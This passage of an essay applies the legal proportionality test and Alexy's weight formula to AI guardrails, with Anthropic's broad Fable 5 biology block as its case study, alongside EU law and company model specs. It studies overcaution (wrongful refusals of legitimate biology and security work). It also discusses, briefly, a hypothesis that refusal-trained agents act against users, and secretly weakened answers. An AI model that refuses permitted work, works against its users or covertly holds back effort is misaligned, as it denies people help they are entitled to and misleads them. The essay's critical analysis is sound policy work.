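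simeon_c proposes experiments that could settle the matter. One would give a model tasks that range from close to cybersecurity to plainly unrelated, and measure how often it acts against the user. The hypothesis predicts a steep rise near the forbidden subject. The tasks would have to be equally difficult, or the rise might only reflect harder work. Another would compare models with and without trained refusals, under content filters of varying strictness. Anthropic already makes "helpful-only" versions of its models without safeguards for internal tests, so it could run this comparison itself.

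The result would affect which guardrail a developer should choose. simeon_c would remove most security safeguards and, in biology, keep the classifiers but drop the trained refusals. If the hypothesis is right, moving protection from the model to separate classifiers could make agents more reliable for honest users. It would also remove a layer of defence that still works when a classifier fails. The post suggests, more tentatively, that filters alone might cause the same behaviour because they can end an agent's run, so relying on classifiers might not solve the problem.

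## Testing whether a guardrail is proportionate

Even a precise guardrail stops some legitimate users, and someone has to judge whether that is justified. Courts make similar judgements when a government limits people's rights to protect the public. Many use a proportionality test, which requires a restriction to serve a proper aim, help achieve it, go no further than needed, and do more good than harm. A provider that carefully weighed the harm from its guardrail's errors could still fail this test if a milder kind of guardrail would have worked just as well.

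### The four questions

The test developed in German administrative law, and the European courts later adopted it. British judges use a more structured version based on Canadian case law. Lord Reed (2026), the president of the UK Supreme Court, explains it in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*. In simplified form, the judge considers four questions:

1. **Aim:** Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
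2. **Suitability:** Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. **Necessity:** Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the objective without an unacceptable loss of effectiveness?
4. **Balance:** Does the harm to the people affected outweigh what the measure is likely to achieve?

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy divides the test into three parts. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* notes that lawyers traditionally treat the aim as part of suitability, so the difference is mostly in how the parts are counted.

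*Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (Alexy, 2014) illustrates suitability and necessity with two German cases. One law required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting examination. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down because shooting skills did not make falconry safer or better. Another rule banned sweets made of puffed rice, such as Easter rabbits, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The court found the ban unnecessary because a label would have protected shoppers equally well.

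When no milder measure works equally well, the court has to balance. Alexy's rule is that the more a measure harms one interest, the more important the competing interest must be. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses this as a formula. With slightly different symbols, it is

*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂).

The top line describes the interest that the measure restricts, and the bottom line describes the interest it protects. *I*₁ is the severity of the restriction, and *I*₂ is the severity of the harm that would follow without the restriction. *A* is the general importance of each interest, and *R* is the reliability of the evidence about each effect. If *W* is above 1, the restriction is disproportionate. If *W* equals 1, the decision-maker may choose whether to impose the restriction.

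Alexy grades severity as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and evidence as reliable (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). He applies the formula to a judgment that upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, although the court thought the evidence for the ban was only plausible. If the two interests are equally important in general and the threat to public health is serious, a moderate restriction gives 2 / (4 × ½) = 1, which is permissible. A serious restriction gives 4 / (4 × ½) = 2, which is not permissible. A serious restriction therefore needs better evidence than a moderate one.

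### From courts to online services

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek applied proportionality to social media companies in *Governing Online Speech* (2021), which describes Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks. Facebook introduced the ban in March 2020 to stop people from exploiting the pandemic, but its automated filters also blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for medical staff, and they missed some scammers' advertisements. Facebook relaxed the ban in June, well after many experts had begun to recommend masks.

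Douek argues that a company moderating posts at this scale can't avoid mistakes, so it must decide which kinds of error it prefers and defend that choice publicly. It also has to assess the proportionality of its rules, because it can't do so separately for every post. Douek leaves open how broad each rule should be.

Whether a guardrail seems proportionate can depend on how broad the rule is. "Biology" covers both pandemic viruses and the natural selection of giraffes. If a provider defends one rule for the whole subject, the danger of the viruses seems to justify blocking questions about giraffes. If school biology, clinical questions and virology had separate rules, the provider would have to justify each restriction.

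A general rule can be proportionate even if it produces some hard cases, as Reed points out. This helps a provider defend a virology rule that occasionally stops a vaccine researcher, but the defence is weak if most of the people the rule stops are hard cases like that researcher.

### Evidence a provider could produce

To show that a guardrail has a proper aim, a provider should name the specific harm it wants to prevent, such as unvetted users getting laboratory help with pandemic pathogens. "Safety" is too vague to test, because almost any block could serve it.

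A measured reduction in misuse would be evidence that a guardrail is suitable. Suppose hired attackers complete 40% of a set of harmful tasks without the guardrail, 5% with it, and 30% with another public model. The guardrail then reduces their success by only 10 percentage points, not 35, because they can switch to the other model. The provider should report this result for each type of request, since a block might greatly reduce misuse in virology but have no effect in school biology.

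To test necessity, the provider should run the same tests on milder designs, such as a narrower classifier, partial answers or vetted access. Suppose a broad classifier catches 99% of harmful biology requests and stops 60% of legitimate ones, while a narrower one catches 97% and stops 9%. On Alexy's strict definition, the broad classifier is necessary because the narrower one isn't equally effective. In the British version, a judge could accept the loss of two points of detection and decide that the broad classifier restricts too much. A provider should say which version it uses, because under Alexy's version a small gain in detection is enough to rule out a much milder design at the necessity stage.

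To judge whether a guardrail prevents enough harm to justify what legitimate users lose, the provider needs to estimate both, with the losses broken down by group. It should also state how confident it is in each estimate. It can usually count blocked requests fairly accurately, but its estimate of the harm prevented may rest on a few simulated attacks.

### Notice, reasons, appeal and a review date

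Douek argues that a company can't be applying proportionality if it keeps its reasoning secret, because the method consists of giving reasons that other people can challenge. For an AI service, this begins with telling users when a guardrail has changed what they receive. A general reason, such as "This request falls under our restrictions on toxin design," can help a biologist decide what to do next without revealing which words triggered the classifier.

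Users also need a way to correct mistakes. Douek considers spam filters a successful example of this kind of balancing. People tolerate the filters' errors partly because the filters have become accurate, and partly because users can usually recover a message from the spam folder. An AI service could offer a button for reporting a wrongful stop, have experts review a sample of the reports, and publish how often the experts reversed the stop.

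A review date matters most for emergency measures. When the pandemic forced social media companies to rely more on automated moderation, they warned that mistakes would increase. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that often criticises such moderation, accepted the decision but urged them to make it temporary. A provider that launches a broad block could commit to publishing its error rates after 60 days, then narrowing the block or justifying it again. Without a date, the provider can keep postponing the review, especially if the block affects few users.

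### What binds whom

Constitutional proportionality binds public authorities, so a biologist generally can't ask a court to apply the four questions directly to Anthropic. Constitutional values can still influence disputes between private parties. *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (Alexy, 2003) describes a 1958 German case in which a lower court had used ordinary civil law to order a man named Lüth to stop calling for a boycott of films by a prominent Nazi-era director. The Constitutional Court reversed the order because the lower court should have weighed Lüth's freedom of expression. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook could set stricter speech rules than criminal law does, but had to tell users about removals and give them a chance to respond.

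Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to explain their restrictions on the content users provide, and to enforce them in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. When a hosting service removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends their account, for breaking the law or the service's terms, Article 17 requires it to give the user specific reasons. The service must also disclose any use of automated tools and explain how the user can challenge the decision.

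Lawmakers wrote these duties for services that carry other people's content, so they fit AI assistants poorly. The user provides the prompt but the model writes the answer, so it is unclear whether refusing to answer restricts information the user provided. Article 17 would apply more naturally to a suspended account, if the assistant counts as a hosting service at all. The Act has further duties for online platforms, including a complaints system. But EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public, which a private chat doesn't do.

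On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the Digital Services Act, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the decision rests on the service's 159.1 million search users in the EU, and that how far the duties extend to ordinary chat is unsettled. They argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

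From January 2027, OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of the designated service, undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. These risks include harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of information, and OpenAI's measures against them must be proportionate. A researcher could therefore try to obtain data on wrongful refusals, at least for search. Anthropic had no such duties when it launched Fable 5 in June.

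The EU's AI Act applies to AI models more directly, but it mostly pushes providers towards more protection. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those providers must always consider. The code uses "proportionate" to mean that safety effort should match the risk. Neither the Act nor the code limits how many legitimate requests a provider may refuse.

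### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have set standards for their own models that are closer to proportionality than most of these laws. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, treats unhelpfulness as a real downside and says that refusing is never automatically safe. It says Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choose the best response to the whole group. A few bad actors don't justify refusing most requests, but one in a million could be enough to justify refusing the most dangerous ones.

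Claude may decline without explaining why, but it should tell users what it won't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere. It shouldn't give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending to do its best. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 did roughly the same thing at the service level.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to assume good intentions and not to refuse a subject merely because it is sensitive. When a user's purpose is unclear, the model should generally help or ask a question. It may openly decline a task, but it shouldn't secretly hold back effort. Both documents forbid serious help with biological weapons, whatever the user says.

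These norms apply to the model, not the classifiers around it. Claude could follow its constitution perfectly while a classifier blocked every biology question before Claude answered. To meet the standard it has set for Claude, Anthropic would have to apply that standard to the whole service and measure the model and the classifiers together.

### Fable 5's biology block

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. The aim of preventing biological attacks easily passes the first question. In its August post, Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic also says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

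The block is plausibly suitable for questions about virology and toxin design, where the weaker model gives an attacker less help. For questions about giraffes or a patient's cholesterol, it looks unsuitable, like the falconers' shooting examination. Anthropic's best reply is that attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so a wide block gives them fewer ways to get help. Measuring how often attackers got dangerous help from Fable 5 through questions that looked like coursework or health advice could support this reply, but Anthropic hasn't published such a result for the launch version.

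Necessity is the hardest question. Anthropic compares the block with delaying the whole model. During a delay, biologists would have had only the older models for all their work. With the block, they had an older model for biology and Fable 5 for everything else, and other users got Fable 5 weeks or months earlier. The block therefore left almost everyone better off than a delay would have.

But Anthropic had other options besides delay. It could have started earlier on the narrower rules it introduced in August. The revision took several weeks, so it might have been ready by June, or after a short delay. Anthropic could also have opened a vetting programme for biologists at launch. Whether either option was practical depends on how early Anthropic knew what Fable 5 could do, and on how well a rushed classifier would have resisted attack. Only Anthropic has that information, so it should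 have to provide it.

An anonymous biologist makes the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from June 2026. The biologist argues that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must prove that it is unusually dangerous, and that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claim. One of those tests is a multiple-choice virology exam, which may be a poor measure of whether someone could make a weapon.

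The biologist also examined BioMysteryBench, a separate biology test released by Anthropic, and reports finding several errors within an hour. In one question, the expected answer was a human organ, but the data came from mouse genes. The post concedes that some of its criticisms may be mistaken, and a careless public test doesn't prove that the confidential ones are careless. The post's sponsor, Mechanize, also has an interest in faster AI development because it builds training tasks for AI companies. Even so, a provider can't expect outsiders to accept a severe restriction based on evidence that no independent expert has checked.

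On the final question, Alexy's formula shows that the two sides disagree about how reliable Anthropic's evidence is. The calculation assumes that the loss to professional biologists is certain but moderate, since a weaker model still answers, that the possible harm is serious, and that the two interests are equally important in general. If Anthropic's evidence is plausible, *W* is 2 / (4 × ½) = 1, and the company may keep the block. If the evidence is merely not evidently false, *W* is 2 / (4 × ¼) = 2, and the block is disproportionate.

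The block on professional virology, toxicology and molecular design was defensible as a temporary measure, because the possible harm was extreme and users could see that a weaker model had answered. The block on health and school questions is much harder to defend, because it had the weakest connection to the aim and the August revision showed that a narrower rule was possible. The broader block was acceptable for a few weeks only if Anthropic couldn't have built the narrower rule sooner.

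Whether a guardrail is proportionate can also change over time. In the August post, Anthropic promised researchers a route to Fable 5's biology capabilities but set no date. Once it began vetting biologists, the remaining block on unvetted users became easier to justify, because some of the people who most needed access could get it through vetting. The existence of that route also made it harder to justify turning away qualified biologists who work outside the institutions the programme favours.

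### Matching the design to the situation

Whether a guardrail is proportionate depends mainly on how bad the possible harm is, how clearly the request is harmful or harmless, and what the provider has verified about the user.

| Possible harm | Request | User | Design most likely to be proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Ambiguous, such as a cruel joke about a colleague | Anyone | Answer, and act only on repeated abuse |
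| Serious | Clearly defensive, such as repairing a known software flaw | Anyone | Full answer |
| Serious | Ambiguous, such as writing an exploit for a crash | Unverified | Explain and repair the flaw, withhold the exploit and say so |
| Serious | The same exploit | Verified defender | Full answer, with logging |
| Catastrophic | Clearly harmless, such as school biology or a blood test | Anyone | Full answer, or a short block with a published end date |
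| Catastrophic | Ambiguous, such as designing a protein that binds a toxin | Unverified | Visible fallback and a route to vetting |
| Catastrophic | The same protein design | Verified biologist | Full answer, with monitoring |
| Catastrophic | Hazardous research, such as making a virus more transmissible for a vaccine study | Verified biologist | Expert review of the project first |
| Catastrophic | Clearly harmful, such as planning an attack with a pathogen | Anyone | Refusal |

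Vetting makes it safer to loosen a guardrail for the users who pass, but the provider still needs a well-designed guardrail for everyone else. In the earlier example, 970 of every 1,000 people who request an exploit are defenders and 30 are attackers. If vetting admits 60% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers, the vetted group contains 582 defenders and 3 attackers, so the share of attackers falls from 3% to about 0.5%. But the other 388 defenders, two-fifths of the legitimate users, don't benefit if the provider refuses their requests.

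The table also applies only if the provider has sorted the request correctly. When a classifier can't tell clearly harmless requests from ambiguous ones, the provider may need the stricter design for both until the classifier improves. It should then count the extra stops as a burden on users caused by its own imprecision.

### Objections to the test

The proportionality test doesn't require a company to wait for proof of harm, which might come too late to prevent a pandemic. In the cannabis case, plausible evidence was enough for a moderate restriction, and Fable 5's visible fallback is arguably moderate too. The test does rule out a severe restriction that rests indefinitely on weak evidence. Precaution also applies to the guardrail itself, since a block that delays a vaccine could lead to deaths.

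The anonymous biologist adds that technology improves gradually, so society can respond to problems as they appear. This argument is good when harms start small and can be reversed, as with most fraud, but it is weaker for an engineered pathogen, because the first clear evidence of the danger might be an outbreak.

Others object that balancing is too vague to constrain anyone. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that judges have no rational standards for weighing one value against another, so they do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Alexy replies with a German case about health warnings on tobacco. A warning label restricts manufacturers only slightly, and the health risks of smoking are high, so people can reasonably agree that the label is justified without measuring either exactly.

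That reply works for easy cases, but Fable 5's biology block is a hard one. Alexy also offers a finer scale of nine grades, in which a middling restriction counts as 16 and a very serious one as 256. If a pandemic gets the top grade, *W* falls to 16 / (256 × ¼) = 0.25, even with the weakest grade of evidence. On this scale, the block is clearly justified, though it was disproportionate on the three-grade scale. Alexy says that the numbers only illustrate an argument and that people must defend each grade with reasons, so the formula shouldn't be used to calculate whether a block is justified.

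The vagueness is a serious problem, but the alternatives may be no better. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* observes that criticism of balancing matters in practice only if there is a convincing substitute. Douek makes a similar point about social media companies, which had been inventing rules in response to each crisis. If a provider answers the four questions publicly, it can still reach the wrong result, but its critics can see whether they disagree with it about the evidence, the severity of the harm or the available alternatives.

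A third objection is that a private company may offer whatever product it likes. EU law gives weight to this objection, since the text of the Digital Services Act published by the Council of the EU (2022) names the freedom to conduct a business alongside users' freedom of expression and information. Someone who dislikes a cautious chatbot can usually choose another, but this argument is weakest for the most capable models. If, as Anthropic said, attackers couldn't find Fable 5's biology capabilities anywhere else, honest biologists couldn't either, and switching services wouldn't replace what they lost.

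Finally, a provider that applies the test to itself has a commercial interest in the result, which can distort it in either direction. Blocking biology let Anthropic start selling Fable 5 to everyone else sooner, which gave it a reason to accept a crude block. Wrongful stops drive customers away, which gives a provider a reason to loosen a guardrail too far. Liability can instead lead a provider to make it too strict. Douek explains that a platform gains very little from any single post, so it will remove too much if the law punishes it for each harmful post it misses.

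Douek proposes that regulators or independent auditors check the system instead of punishing individual mistakes, much as bank auditors check whether a bank has adequate controls. For a guardrail, the auditors would need confidential access to the misuse tests, a random sample of blocked requests, and the results for any milder designs the provider rejected. They should also be able to test those designs themselves, because a provider that prefers a broad block has little reason to test them well.
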